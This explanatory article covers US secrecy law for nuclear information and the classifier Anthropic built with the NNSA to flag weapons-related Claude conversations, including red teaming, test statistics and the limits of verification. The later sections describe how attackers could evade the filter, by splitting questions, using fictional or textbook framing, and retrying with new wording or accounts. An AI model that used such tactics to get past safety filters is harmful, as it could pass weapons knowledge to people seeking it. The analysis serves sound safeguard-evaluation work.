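# Government and industry safeguards for classified information in AI models, and who verifies that they work

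## What is restricted technical information, and why do AI companies need the government to find it?

Safeguards for classified information in AI models are measures that companies and governments use to stop a model from helping someone build a weapon with knowledge that the law keeps secret. They include training the model to refuse, filtering conversations, checking who holds an account, and monitoring for misuse. For most harmful subjects, a company can write and test the rules itself because its staff can find out what a dangerous answer looks like. They often can't do this for nuclear weapons, because much of the important knowledge is secret, and an engineer who has never seen it can't reliably tell a confident mistake from a real weapons secret.

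Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, went to the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Department of Energy responsible for nuclear weapons, and built a nuclear filter with its help. Anthropic needed that help because people who know the restricted information are not allowed to share it, which also makes it hard for outsiders to check whether such a filter works.

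### How the US government keeps secrets

Most US government secrets fall under a presidential order, *Classified National Security Information* (Obama, 2009), which sets three levels according to the harm a leak could do to national security: damage for Confidential, serious damage for Secret, and exceptionally grave damage for Top Secret. Only an authorised official can classify information under the order. The official must be able to describe the damage, and can classify only information that the government owns, produces or controls. The order still defined the rules in August 2026, according to a post from the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (2026).

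A clearance is the government's finding that a person is fit to see secrets up to a certain level. To see any particular secret, the person must also sign a nondisclosure agreement and have a "need to know" the information, according to The IT Law Wiki. Quist's *Security Classification of Information* traces the need-to-know rule to the Second World War, when civilian scientists advising the military imposed it on themselves, partly to convince the armed services that academics could keep secrets. General Groves then enforced it strictly in the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. The government later created separate clearances for nuclear secrets, with Q covering all of them and L covering only those classified as Confidential.

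Obama's order also lets officials classify a collection of individually unclassified facts if the collection reveals a connection that deserves protection and that the separate facts do not show. This rule matters a good deal for AI because collecting scattered facts is much of what people use language models for.

### Restricted Data and "born secret"

A separate law governs nuclear information. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which Congress replaced in 1954, created a category called Restricted Data. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018) defines it as all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, on the production of special nuclear material (chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium), and on the use of that material to produce energy. The definition excludes data that the government has declassified or moved to another category.

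Information that fits the definition of Restricted Data belongs to that category from the moment it exists, even if no official has marked it. People call such information "born classified" or "born secret". The government does not have to own it. A physicist who works out a weapon principle at home from library books may have produced Restricted Data, and Quist notes the odd result that she might then have no right to keep her own work because she lacks a clearance. The Act allows her to work out the principle but forbids her to pass the result to anyone without authorisation.

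In practice, the doctrine is less automatic than its name suggests. Only the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy may classify privately generated information. They must do so in writing, and the department must then give public notice without revealing the details. According to Quist, this procedure was first used in June 2001, for a laser method of separating isotopes. It is unclear how it would work for text that a commercial model generates on request, but the department, not the company, would decide whether to classify the text.

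The line between open and secret often runs through the middle of a subject. The same regulations contain a list of presumptions, from which officials start when they judge a particular piece of information:

| Generally open | Generally Restricted Data |
|---|---|
| General descriptions of how nuclear material production works | Details of the critical steps or components in that production |
| Properties of uranium and plutonium at standard temperature and pressure | Properties of materials under the conditions of a nuclear explosion, where they are mainly useful for weapons work |
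| Date, place and yield range of US nuclear tests | Yields and capabilities of specific weapons |
| Civilian power reactors, apart from uranium enrichment | Features of military reactors that civilian ones do not share |

A filter for the word "plutonium" could not separate restricted from unrestricted information, because the word appears in both. The difference depends on how detailed the information is and what the detail could be used for, and the public list is not nearly specific enough for an engineer to tell where restricted information begins.

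### The hydrogen bomb article

For decades, private parties mostly complied when the government objected. In 1950 the Atomic Energy Commission, which then ran the US nuclear programme, asked *Scientific American* to cut parts of an article on the hydrogen bomb by the physicist Hans Bethe. By Quist's account, the magazine deleted several sentences and destroyed 3,000 copies it had already printed.

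In February 1979, the managing editor of *The Progressive*, a magazine in Madison, Wisconsin, sent the Department of Energy a copy of an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, by the freelance writer Howard Morland, and asked it to verify the technical accuracy. Officials concluded that a significant portion was Secret Restricted Data and offered to help rewrite those passages. The magazine answered that it would publish unless a court stopped it, and the government sued.

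Morland and his editors argued that the article contained only material already in the public domain, which any diligent seeker could find. The government conceded that some of the material was public but said that a core of it had never appeared in print. It also claimed the power to censor public facts if someone combined them in a way that did grave and immediate harm. Bethe, this time on the government's side, swore that the public literature did not reveal the design concepts in the manuscript.

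The trial judge in *United States v. Progressive, Inc*, Warren (1979), sided with the government. He found ideas in the article that he could not find in the public realm, and on 26 March he issued a preliminary injunction, to his knowledge the first of its kind against a publication in US history. He did not consider the article a do-it-yourself guide, since a hydrogen bomb requires a large industry and many skilled people, but he thought it could help a medium-sized country avoid some dead ends. He also gave weight to the skill it had taken to pick out the relevant public facts and ask the right questions. Because a thermonuclear war could not be undone, he considered it a greater risk than an injury to press freedom, which a later court could repair.

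In June the defendants presented stronger evidence. Two government reports had been on the open shelves of the Los Alamos library for several years because officials had declassified them by mistake, and both sides agreed that one of them revealed the ideas in dispute. Newspaper and magazine articles had also begun to touch on the subject. Warren (1979) kept the injunction in a second ruling in *United States v. Progressive, Inc*. He held that the error had not legally put the reports in the public domain, and that the press articles were speculative compared with Morland's accurate and detailed account.

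Then others published essentially the same information. The government dropped the suit, the injunction ended, and the article appeared in November 1979, according to MTSU's *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.)*. Quist counts this as the only time the government had taken a private party to court over Restricted Data after it refused to comply. Because the case stopped at a preliminary injunction, it is a weak precedent for how broadly "born secret" applies.

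The case is a better guide to the practical problem. The government objected to what a writer had put together, rather than to the use of stolen documents, and the judge treated the assembled whole as more dangerous than its scattered parts. A chatbot that has learned from public text raises the same worry, but it can assemble the information for anyone who asks.

### Why neither side can simply show the other

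*The Progressive* had asked the department whether its article was accurate. An AI company would like to ask the same about its model's answers, but officials would have difficulty replying. The Code of Federal Regulations prohibits people with access to Restricted Data from confirming or expanding on the accuracy or secrecy of anything in the open literature that is, or might be, Restricted Data, because the comment itself can do damage. A chatbot's answers are not quite open literature, but the same reasoning applies, because an expert who tells an uncleared engineer which of ten answers is correct reveals the correct answer.

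The department cannot just lend out a set of secret questions either. Its permits let businesses use some Restricted Data, but under the Code of Federal Regulations (1976) they exclude the design, manufacture and use of atomic weapons, which is the part an AI company would need. The data also require specially authorised computers. NNSA (2026) announced the first cloud system with enterprise authorisation to process Secret Restricted Data only in June 2026, and built it for its own laboratories, plants and sites.

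Giving a few of the company's engineers clearances would be of limited help. Those engineers could not share what they learned with uncleared colleagues. If they wrote the secrets into a filter, the filter would presumably become classified too, since the regulations treat any electronic material that contains or reveals classified information as classified matter. The company could not then run the filter on its ordinary servers.

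The company also has information to withhold. The best test of a filter is the traffic it will meet in use, which consists of users' private conversations. Privacy law and the company's promises to its customers limit what it may share, and most users don't expect their chats to reach a nuclear weapons agency. Anthropic describes the gap between the two institutions, rather than the engineering, as the hardest part of its work with the NNSA. The partners worked around this gap by using invented test conversations.

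A detailed public list of what the filter blocks would let anybody check it, but it would also point to the secrets. If the list covered questions about one property of one alloy within a certain range of pressures and left out the neighbouring ranges, a foreign weapons designer would learn where to look without seeing a classified page. Something like this happened in the *Progressive* case. The argument centred on three concepts that the government had called the essential secret of the hydrogen bomb, and Warren named all three in his June ruling, which is now public.

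Officials take the risk seriously enough to restrict even the department's classification guides, which set out, topic by topic, what is secret and at which level. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Management of Restricted Data (RD), Formerly Restricted Data (FRD)*, agencies must limit the guides to people with a need to know, even when a guide is not itself classified. The presumptions in the table above are broad enough to print safely, but a filter needs the detail in the guides.

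### What a filter does, and two ways to test

This kind of filter is a classifier, an AI system that labels a conversation as concerning or benign so that the company can block it or have someone review it. Anthropic compares its own to an email spam filter. The AI term is unrelated to classified information, though the Department of Energy also uses "classifier" for a trained person who decides whether a document contains Restricted Data.

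A classifier can miss a concerning conversation, which might help someone build a bomb, or flag a benign one (a false positive), which might stop a student from getting help with her nuclear engineering coursework. The detection rate is the share of concerning conversations that the classifier flags. If testers give it 200 concerning conversations and it flags 180, the detection rate is 90%.

The two errors trade off against each other. Classifiers of this kind typically give each conversation a score, and the company picks the score at which to act. A lower cut-off catches more of the dangerous conversations but also flags more of the harmless ones. A detection rate therefore means little without the false positive rate, because a filter that flagged every conversation would detect 100% of the concerning ones and still be useless.

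Testing a model's filter is different from testing the model itself. A capability evaluation measures what the model can do, often with its safeguards reduced or removed. For example, weapons scientists with security clearances might ask an unfiltered model a series of design questions and grade the answers against what they know. A safeguard evaluation measures whether the protections on the deployed product block what they are meant to block. Testers might take a request that the filter should catch, rewrite it as a scene from a novel, and see whether they get an answer.

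Testing what a model knows is different from testing whether its filter works. A model with alarming knowledge can have an effective filter, and a model with fairly little such knowledge can have a filter that anyone could bypass. When a company announces that a government has tested its model, it helps to know which test the government ran.

The NNSA is the natural examiner for nuclear questions, but other agencies also have a role. CAISI is the US Commerce Department's centre for testing AI models; in autumn 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. Its British counterpart is the AI Security Institute (UK AISI). The National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications and protects the US government's most sensitive networks, has expertise in hacking. A presidential order of June 2026 directs national security agencies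 to create a framework for evaluating AI risks, according to the law firm McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*, and the level of hacking ability at which the order covers a model is classified.

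## How did Anthropic and the US nuclear agency build their filter?

According to Anthropic, its partnership with NNSA started in April 2024, and agency staff spent about a year trying to make Claude misbehave before the two began developing protections together. Anthropic announced the finished classifier in August 2025, so the joint development probably took a few months.

### Taking the model to the secrets

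An AI company cannot receive weapons secrets, so Anthropic let NNSA experts test its model. Axios first reported the arrangement in November 2024, in *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info*. The experts had been red teaming Claude 3 Sonnet to see whether someone could use it for dangerous nuclear purposes, such as developing a weapon. Anthropic had prepared Claude for government use through its existing partnership with Amazon's cloud business. It believed this was the first use of a leading AI model in a top secret environment.

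A test of this kind has to run on a secure system because a weapons scientist's verdict on an answer can give away a secret, and even her choice of question may reveal what the government considers important. On an ordinary account, her questions and verdicts would be stored on Anthropic's servers. Axios did not report whether the system also had the special authorisation that Restricted Data requires, so it is unclear how freely the testers could type in real weapons information.

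The pilot was due to run until February 2025 and to include Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic had released in June 2024. Testing successive models makes sense because a newer one may contain more knowledge or refuse differently. Neither Axios nor Anthropic reported whether the testers encountered Claude's usual refusals, so it is unclear whether the NNSA was running a capability evaluation, a safeguard evaluation or both. A poor answer could therefore mean either that the model lacked the knowledge or that it withheld it.

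Anthropic did not disclose the findings because the testing was sensitive. It told Axios it planned to share them with scientific laboratories and other organisations so they could run their own tests.

Anthropic is the source of the April start date in both the Axios report and the company's own 2025 post. Wendin Smith, then an associate administrator at the NNSA, confirmed the agency's interest in a statement to Axios, but the part Axios published doesn't include a date.

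The project fitted government policy at the time. In an October 2024 national security memorandum, President Biden called on the Energy Department and other agencies to test AI safety in classified settings. That August, Anthropic and OpenAI had agreed to let the AI Safety Institute, which later became CAISI, test their models before release. The partnership continued after the change of president, though Axios had doubted that such partnerships would, and by the summer of 2025 the Energy Department's national laboratories had joined the work on the filter.

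### Turning warning signs into a classifier

After a year of red teaming, NNSA staff had a good idea of what a worrying conversation with Claude looks like. They used a list of risk indicators to explain this to people who could not see the classified information that made such conversations worrying. The list was meant to separate conversations about developing nuclear weapons from harmless ones about energy, medicine or policy.

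Anthropic wrote that the NNSA had prepared the list at a classification level that allowed the company's team to receive it, but did not name the level. The list was presumably unclassified, since Anthropic built it into a filter that runs on ordinary commercial traffic. It may still not have been public, because the government also limits the circulation of some unclassified nuclear information.

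A list that uncleared engineers are allowed to read has to be vaguer than the knowledge behind it. For instance, the NNSA could tell engineers to look out for questions about how materials behave in a nuclear explosion, but not which property matters most. The filter therefore either flags some harmless questions along with the dangerous ones or has gaps where the NNSA could not safely describe the danger, and it may well do both. Only someone who has the list and knows the secrets could say how much.

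Anthropic's Policy and Safeguards teams turned the list into a classifier that could identify concerning questions in real time. The company has not explained how, but engineers commonly do this in one of two ways. They can give the list to a language model as instructions and have it score each conversation, or they can use the list to write many labelled examples and train a model on them to label new conversations. Instructions are quick to change when an expert objects to a result. A small trained model is usually cheaper to run on millions of conversations, but it learns only what is in its examples, including any mistakes.

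### Test questions that both sides could see

The partners then tested the classifier on synthetic prompts, because users' chats were private and the NNSA's own knowledge was secret.

The NNSA supplied example prompts, and Anthropic used them to generate test cases, some concerning and some benign. A company spokesperson put the number at more than 300, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. Because the test conversations were invented, they revealed nothing private about users, and if they were based only on shareable examples, they should not have contained classified information either. Engineers without security clearances could therefore look at the same text as weapons experts.

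Each round of testing then went as follows:

1. Anthropic wrote prompts, each with an expected label of concerning or benign.
2. It ran them through the classifier and sent the results to the NNSA.
3. The NNSA compared the classifier's scores with the expected labels and gave feedback.
4. Anthropic adjusted its approach, and the partners repeated the cycle.

The agency's knowledge entered the test in the third step. Suppose a prompt about a neutron source was labelled "benign" but received a high score. The filter might have made a mistake, or the engineer who labelled the prompt might have missed what was wrong with it. An engineer without a security clearance often can't tell which, but an NNSA expert can say that the label should change without revealing why.

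In Anthropic's published test, the filter flagged 94.8% of the concerning prompts and none of the benign ones, and 96.2% of all its labels were correct. How informative these figures are depends partly on how many prompts of each kind the test included. The filter missed the remaining 5.2% of concerning prompts. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* originally described these as harmless conversations that the filter had labelled harmful, but the outlet later corrected the error.

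The accounts also differ on how Anthropic used the synthetic prompts. Axios reported that Anthropic used them to train the classifier as well as test it, whereas Anthropic mentioned only testing. If the same prompts were used for both, the result would be much less impressive, because a classifier can do well on examples it has already learned from. Even if Axios was mistaken, there is a milder form of the same problem, because Anthropic refined the filter after seeing the results, tested it again, and did not report whether the final figures came from new prompts.

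Anthropic also does not describe the NNSA attacking the finished filter or testing it on unseen prompts of the agency's own. The agency's experts had attacked the model earlier, and they later reviewed the filter's scores on prompts that Anthropic had written. They may have done more in private.

### What happened on real conversations

Anthropic announced the filter on 21 August 2025, when it was already running. The company called it an experimental addition to its safeguards and said it monitored a percentage of Claude traffic, but did not give the percentage. Axios described the amount as limited. The share of concerning conversations the filter catches depends as much on that percentage as on its detection rate. If Anthropic monitored a random tenth of all conversations, a filter that detected 94.8% of the concerning ones it checked would catch about 9.5% of the total. Claude's trained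 refusals and Anthropic's other safeguards would still apply to the rest.

Accounts also differed on what the filter does when it finds something. Semafor's *Anthropic develops anti-nuke AI tool* (2025) reported that it could block concerning conversations, such as those about building nuclear reactors. That example is nearly the opposite of what the partners intended, since they wanted people to be able to discuss nuclear energy freely. Anthropic wrote about flagging and monitoring and never claimed that the filter stopped an answer. If a filter only flags conversations and doesn't block them, the information still reaches the user, and the company can act only afterwards, perhaps by closing the account. Anthropic did not explain what it does once it has confirmed a flag.

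Real conversations were harder to classify than the invented ones. When events in the Middle East put nuclear weapons in the news, people asked Claude about them, and the classifier flagged some conversations that did not involve misuse. Anthropic did not name the events, but they were probably the Israeli and American strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. If so, the filter had been running for about two months before the announcement.

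A second tool corrected these errors using what Anthropic calls hierarchical summarization, which reviews several flagged conversations together. One person's question about how far a country is from a bomb may look suspicious alone, but much less so beside many similar questions from the same week about the same news story. Anthropic reported that, with this context, the tool correctly identified the conversations as talk about current events.

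This design is sensible for monitoring, because some false positives from the classifier are acceptable if a later stage removes them. It would help much less with blocking, where the system has to decide before the user gets an answer and can't wait for similar conversations to arrive. The second stage also reviews only what the classifier has flagged, so it can remove false positives but can't catch dangerous conversations that the classifier missed.

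Anthropic's best evidence that the filter catches misuse in practice came from some of its own red teamers. They were doing routine tests on Claude with deliberately concerning prompts, and the filter flagged those prompts without the red teamers knowing it was running. This is somewhat better evidence than the synthetic test, since nobody had written the prompts with the filter in mind. But Anthropic did not report how many such prompts the red teamers sent or how many the filter missed. The red teamers also had no reason to try to get past a filter they didn't know about, whereas an attacker who has read Anthropic's announcement would have one.

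Anthropic's broader claim, that the classifier performed well on real traffic, is harder to assess. Staff can check whether the flagged conversations were flagged correctly, but to count the misses they would have to search the conversations that the filter passed as harmless, and Anthropic has not described such a search. According to its account, the company rather than the NNSA decided that certain flagged conversations were benign. This hardly matters for conversations about the news, but the company's reviewers would lack the knowledge to judge a technical question near the line between open and restricted physics, and experts who could judge it would not be allowed to read the conversation. The test avoided this problem by using synthetic prompts, which is not possible when reviewing real users' conversations.

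### What nobody outside can see

The published evidence consists of a description of the method, a few percentages and some examples from deployment. This table shows how the rest is divided:

| Material | NNSA | Anthropic | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming findings | Produced them | Received at least some | Nothing |
| Risk indicators | Wrote them | Received them | A one-sentence description |
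| Synthetic prompts and scores | Supplied examples and reviewed the results | Wrote the prompts and ran the test | Summary percentages |
| Real conversations | No access under the arrangement Anthropic described | Monitors a share of them | A few examples in general terms |

There are good reasons to keep the indicators and prompts private. A complete list would hint at the secrets and help people word questions to get past the filter. Those reasons apply less to other unpublished facts, such as the share of traffic the filter monitors, the number of false flags in an average month, or the date of the last test. Anthropic could probably publish rough figures for these without revealing anything about weapons.

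Anthropic has published little about the filter since 2025. When it announced a broader research partnership with the Energy Department, it listed the filter's development among their past projects but gave no new results.

Anthropic's publications about its newest models emphasize risks other than nuclear weapons. AI companies usually release a new model with a system card, a document that describes the model's abilities, testing and safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, opens with a summary of the tests run under the company's policy on catastrophic risks. The summary covers chemical and biological weapons, automated AI research and the risk that the model itself pursues harmful aims, but does not mention nuclear weapons. The same is true of the corresponding summary in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1,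 published three weeks earlier. Fable is the version for general use, and Mythos is the same model with looser safeguards for vetted customers. When the company upgraded both in November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) described Fable's safeguards in cybersecurity and biology as strong.

Summaries leave out a lot, so these don't show that the NNSA has stopped testing Claude or that Anthropic has switched the classifier off. Still, Anthropic discloses noticeably more about its hacking filters. In the summary for Fable 5.1, it acknowledged that those filters would still block some harmless requests, and explained that it had chosen a wider safety margin because the model was better at hacking. It also reported that they produced fewer false positives than the previous Fable's filters had at launch. Readers of the 2025 post on the nuclear classifier would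 want a similar update.

### Has any other company copied it?

In its announcement, Anthropic promised to share its approach with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The approach was meant to serve as a blueprint for any developer that wanted to build similar safeguards with the NNSA. A spokesperson told FedScoop that other companies could easily implement the tool.

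Other companies may find it hard to build an equivalent filter. They can easily copy the general method, which is to get a list of warning signs, build a classifier, test it on invented conversations and have experts check the results. But Anthropic would have been guessing without the NNSA's list and its experts' time. Anthropic said it was making "these resources" available to other companies, but didn't specify whether they included the list or the prompts. The NNSA had cleared the list for Anthropic's team, and other firms might need their own permission. A company with a very different model might also want the agency to red team that model first, since Anthropic's list came out of a year of work on Claude.

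The Forum had begun its own work on nuclear risks shortly before Anthropic's announcement, but on a different problem. It funded workshops for AI developers and nuclear security experts, with a first meeting in July 2025 and another in October. Case Lackner and Kara (2025) reported on them in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Security Governance*, written for the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation, a research and training organisation. They suggested that the AI community had discussed nuclear weapons less than biological ones partly because progress seemed to require secret information. They therefore proposed leaving weapon design aside and concentrating on protecting nuclear materials and power plants. They reasoned that a terrorist group might be able to build a crude bomb from public information, but would first have to steal the plutonium or enriched uranium.

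The experts at the workshops worried mostly about an AI model collecting scattered public records. Licence applications, environmental studies and court papers contain far more about nuclear sites than most attackers could read and understand. A model might combine these records to find a poorly protected site or work out what officials had blacked out. Some experts replied that older software could also search large amounts of data, so the newest models might not add much.

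Anthropic's classifier may not help much against this. The NNSA chose its indicators to pick out conversations about developing nuclear weapons, and someone could compare the fences and cameras at two power plants without mentioning a weapon. Frontier Model Forum's *Research Update* (January 2026) reports that in this area it is hard to find any specifically nuclear knowledge that is harmful by itself, apart from the threat to the site. Many details of how sites are guarded are also sensitive or classified, so the Forum hopes to design tests that avoid them.

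The update mentions classifiers once, as one of several possible safeguards, and links to Anthropic's work. The others include removing dangerous material from a model's training text and publishing less of the sensitive information about nuclear sites. The Forum does not recommend one safeguard over the rest, and it considers it still an open question which industry should act.

The update names only Anthropic as a user of the method, but this is weak evidence that no other company has adopted it. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI-Nuclear Workstream*, the Forum releases material on the subject only after experts have reviewed it, so its members could have exchanged details privately. A company could also have gone to the NNSA directly without announcing it, much as Anthropic did for the first seven months.

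## What does the filter's 96% accuracy figure show?

In the announcement on its main website, Anthropic gave only one figure for the filter's performance, 96% accuracy in preliminary testing. The detection rate and false positive rate were in a longer post on the company's research blog, which the announcement linked to. Axios and FedScoop both repeated the 96% figure, and FedScoop left out the word "preliminary".

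The 96% figure is the share of test prompts that the filter labelled correctly. It is easily confused with the share of dangerous conversations that the filter catches, which was 94.8% in the test, and with the chance that a flagged conversation is dangerous, which could be below 3% on real traffic.

### The size of the test

Neither the text of Anthropic's longer post nor the caption under its chart gives the number of prompts of each kind, but the percentages are enough to work it out roughly. The filter wrongly flagged nothing, so all its errors were concerning prompts that it missed. These misses made up 5.2% of the concerning prompts and 3.8% of all prompts. If p is the share of prompts that were concerning, then:

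0.052 × p = 0.038, so p ≈ 0.73

In a test of 300 prompts, about 219 would have been concerning and 81 benign, and the filter would have missed about 11.

The counts must also be whole numbers that round to the published percentages, which rules out some totals. A total of 300 does not fit, because 11 errors would give an accuracy of 96.3% and 12 would give 96.0%. Anthropic reports more than 300 prompts, and the smallest totals above 300 that fit are 312 to 319. With those totals, the filter would have missed 12 of about 230 concerning prompts, and the test would have included between 79 and 90 benign ones. Some larger totals, starting at 338, also fit. This reconstruction would be wrong if, for example, Anthropic calculated the percentages from only some of the prompts.

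### Why accuracy is the least useful of the three numbers

Nearly three-quarters of the test prompts were concerning, a far higher share than in real traffic. A filter that flagged every prompt would have scored 73% on this test. Anthropic's filter, with the same detection rate and no false positives, would have scored 97.4% if half the prompts had been concerning and 99.5% if one in ten had been, even though it would have been no better at classifying prompts.

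Accuracy is even less informative in real use, where almost every conversation is benign. If one nuclear conversation in a thousand is concerning, a filter that never flags anything is 99.9% accurate. The detection rate and the false positive rate are more useful because neither depends directly on the share of conversations that are concerning.

### How far could chance have moved the results?

The 94.8% detection rate is an estimate from about 230 prompts, and another 230 of the same kind would probably have given a slightly different rate. The usual formula for the margin of error relies on the central limit theorem, which describes how averages behave in large samples. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that this formula is unreliable for AI tests with fewer than a few hundred questions. In their simulations with 100 questions, intervals meant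 to contain the true value 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time.

The Wilson interval, one of the methods they recommend instead, puts the filter's detection rate between about 91% and 97%. The filter might therefore miss between 3 and 9 of every 100 concerning prompts.

The false positive rate is uncertain even though the filter wrongly flagged none of the 81 benign prompts. When a test finds no errors, the usual formula gives a margin of error of zero, which Bowyer and colleagues point to as an obvious failure of the formula. A better approach is to find the highest error rate that could plausibly produce a perfect score by luck. A filter that wrongly flagged 3.6% of benign conversations would have about a 5% chance of getting through 81 benign prompts without a mistake, so by the usual 95% standard the true rate could be as high as about 3.6%. Wilson's method is a bit more cautious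 and gives 4.5%.

Anthropic took the result to suggest that the filter would not flag legitimate educational, medical or research discussions. Eighty-one prompts is a small sample for a claim about three kinds of discussion. If the test divided them evenly, 27 were medical, and a filter that wrongly flagged a tenth of medical conversations would have a 6% chance of flagging none of those 27.

These calculations also assume that the prompts were independent, which they probably weren't. Anthropic generated them from the NNSA's examples, and prompts based on the same example are likely to be similar, so if the filter catches one, it will probably catch the others. Bowyer and colleagues describe the same problem in reading tests that ask several questions about one passage, where ignoring the grouping makes the margin of error too small. If the 230 concerning prompts provided only as much information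 as 60 independent ones, the interval for the detection rate would widen to 86% to 98%. Anthropic has not said how many examples the NNSA supplied, so the real effect could be smaller or larger.

### What happens when dangerous conversations are rare

This example uses assumed numbers, since Anthropic has not published the real ones. Suppose that people have 1,000,000 conversations with Claude, of which 10,000 are about nuclear subjects, and that 10 of those 10,000 are concerning. Suppose also that the filter checks every conversation and never flags one that isn't about nuclear subjects.

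At the detection rate in the test, the filter would catch 9 or 10 of the 10 concerning conversations. The number of false flags depends on how often it makes a mistake on the other 9,990 nuclear conversations:

| False positive rate | False flags | True flags | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6% (compatible with the test) | About 360 | 9 or 10 | About 2.6% |
| 1% | About 100 | 9 or 10 | About 9% |
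| 0.1% | About 10 | 9 or 10 | About half |

In the first row, the filter would label 96.4% of the nuclear conversations correctly, so Anthropic could truthfully describe it as 96% accurate. But more than 97% of its flags would be wrong, because there are 999 benign nuclear conversations for every concerning one. Even a small error rate on the benign conversations produces far more false flags than there are concerning conversations to catch.

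How much the false flags matter depends on what Anthropic does with them. A small team could read 370 conversations, and the company's second tool, which reviews flagged conversations together, would probably clear many of them first. If the filter instead blocked answers, it would refuse help to about one in 28 people who asked a harmless nuclear question. The results also depend on the assumptions. If only one of the 10,000 nuclear conversations were concerning, even a 0.1% false positive rate would produce about ten false flags for each true one.

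It is hard to say which row of the table is closest to the truth. Anthropic has published false positive figures for its Constitutional Classifiers, a different set of filters that block harmful requests and answers. The first version made Claude refuse an extra 0.38% of harmless queries, and a later version refused 0.05% of them during a month of real traffic. These rates cover all harmless queries, most of which have nothing to do with weapons. If most of the refusals were about sensitive subjects, the rate for those subjects would be much higher than 0.05%. The 0.1% in the table applies only to nuclear conversations, so it would be quite hard to achieve.

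### Adjusting a filter to its own test

The margins of error above cover only luck in the choice of prompts, not the possibility that Anthropic adjusted the filter to suit those prompts, which could matter more. This could have happened in good faith, because the partners tested the filter in rounds and were supposed to improve it after each one.

The choice of cut-off is a simple example. Suppose the filter gives each prompt a score between 0 and 1, and the highest-scoring benign prompt gets 0.61. An engineer who has seen the scores can set the cut-off at 0.62 and report no false positives. But a new benign prompt might score 0.70, which would be a false positive.

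Anthropic wrote that the partners repeated the cycle "to improve precision". In statistics, precision is the share of flags that are correct. If the company meant the word in that sense, earlier versions of the filter had flagged some benign prompts, and the partners adjusted it until it flagged fewer or none. The result of zero false flags would then partly reflect those adjustments, and the 3.6% limit would be too optimistic, because it assumes that the filter had not been adjusted using the same prompts. Anthropic has not reported whether the partners wrote a new set of prompts for the last round. If they did, this problem mostly disappears.

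Other filters have done much worse on new prompts. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) compares several safety filters' performance on 1,300 published test prompts and on 145 prompts that the researchers wrote. Qwen3Guard-8B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, was the best filter on the published prompts, with 91.0% accuracy, but its accuracy fell to 33.8% on the new ones. Every other filter also did substantially worse on the new prompts.

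The new prompts were also harder, so the whole drop can't be attributed to familiarity with the published ones. The published prompts were openly harmful, while the new ones hid the request in a plausible professional context. The study can't fully separate the two causes, so the 57-point drop can't simply be subtracted from Anthropic's result. But both causes could apply to the nuclear filter, which Anthropic refined on a particular kind of prompt and tested on what it called clear examples of harmful and benign exchanges.

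Researchers' standard approach to this problem is to report results on familiar and unfamiliar material separately. For example, *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026) trained a small filter on each of three collections of prompts in turn, then tested each version on prompts from its own collection and from the other two. The scores on the other two collections show how well the filter handles prompts that somebody else wrote for another purpose. Anthropic published one set of scores for the nuclear filter, all from its own prompts.

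### Dangers missing from the list

The partners used the NNSA's list of risk indicators both to build the filter and to decide which conversations counted as concerning. If the list left out a route to a weapon, the engineers would not have trained the filter to recognise it, and they probably would not have written a test prompt about it either. The detection rate would look the same whether or not the list was complete.

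If the indicators covered nine of ten equally common kinds of dangerous conversation, a filter that caught 94.8% of the conversations of those nine kinds and none of the tenth would catch about 85% of all dangerous conversations. It would still score 94.8% on a test based on the indicators.

The filter might do better than this on the missing kind, because classifiers can learn general features of a subject. *Poly-Guard* (2025) compares 19 safety filters across eight domains and finds that those that did well in one part of a domain tended to do well in its other parts. On social media, for instance, the filters that handled private messages well also handled community posts and streaming well. The researchers took this as a sign that the filters had learned more than a set of narrow categories.

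That gives modest reason to hope that a nuclear filter would catch dangerous questions similar to the ones on its list. But a filter can outperform other filters in every part of a domain and still miss a lot. Social media is also very different from weapons physics, where two questions that sound alike to an outsider may differ enormously in how much they reveal.

### Someone who is trying to get past it

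A detection rate is an average over prompts that the testers chose, but attackers will look for prompts that the filter misses. They might split a question into harmless-looking parts or pretend to be writing a textbook. Anthropic has not reported a detection rate for prompts like these, and a score on clear examples is a poor guide to it.

An attacker can also try again with new wording. If each attempt had an independent 5.2% chance of escaping the filter, the chance of at least one getting through would be 50% after 13 attempts and 93% after 50. In practice the attempts would not be independent. A filter that recognises the subject may catch every version, and a disguise that works once may work every time.

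Retrying works better against a filter that blocks answers than against one that only flags conversations. Someone who sends 13 versions of a dangerous question from one monitored account will probably trigger about a dozen flags, and the company may need only one to start investigating him. He would also struggle to learn which version had evaded the filter, because he would get the same response whether or not it had flagged him. Flagging has less of an advantage if he uses a new account for each attempt, or if he needs only one answer and does not care about losing the account.

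### The NNSA as builder and examiner

Anthropic said it had "co-developed" the filter with the NNSA and the Energy Department's laboratories, so the NNSA confirmed the results of a filter it had helped to build. The agency's expertise makes that confirmation valuable, but it is not independent verification, which requires a party that did not build the safeguard, does not depend on its success and can report failure.

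The main worry is that the NNSA would make the same mistake twice. An expert who overlooks a warning sign when she writes the list will probably overlook it again when she checks the labels. People who have spent months on a filter also usually want it to succeed, and both organisations were presenting this one as a model for other partnerships. But the NNSA has a strong reason to want the filter to actually work, since the agency exists partly to stop the spread of nuclear weapons.

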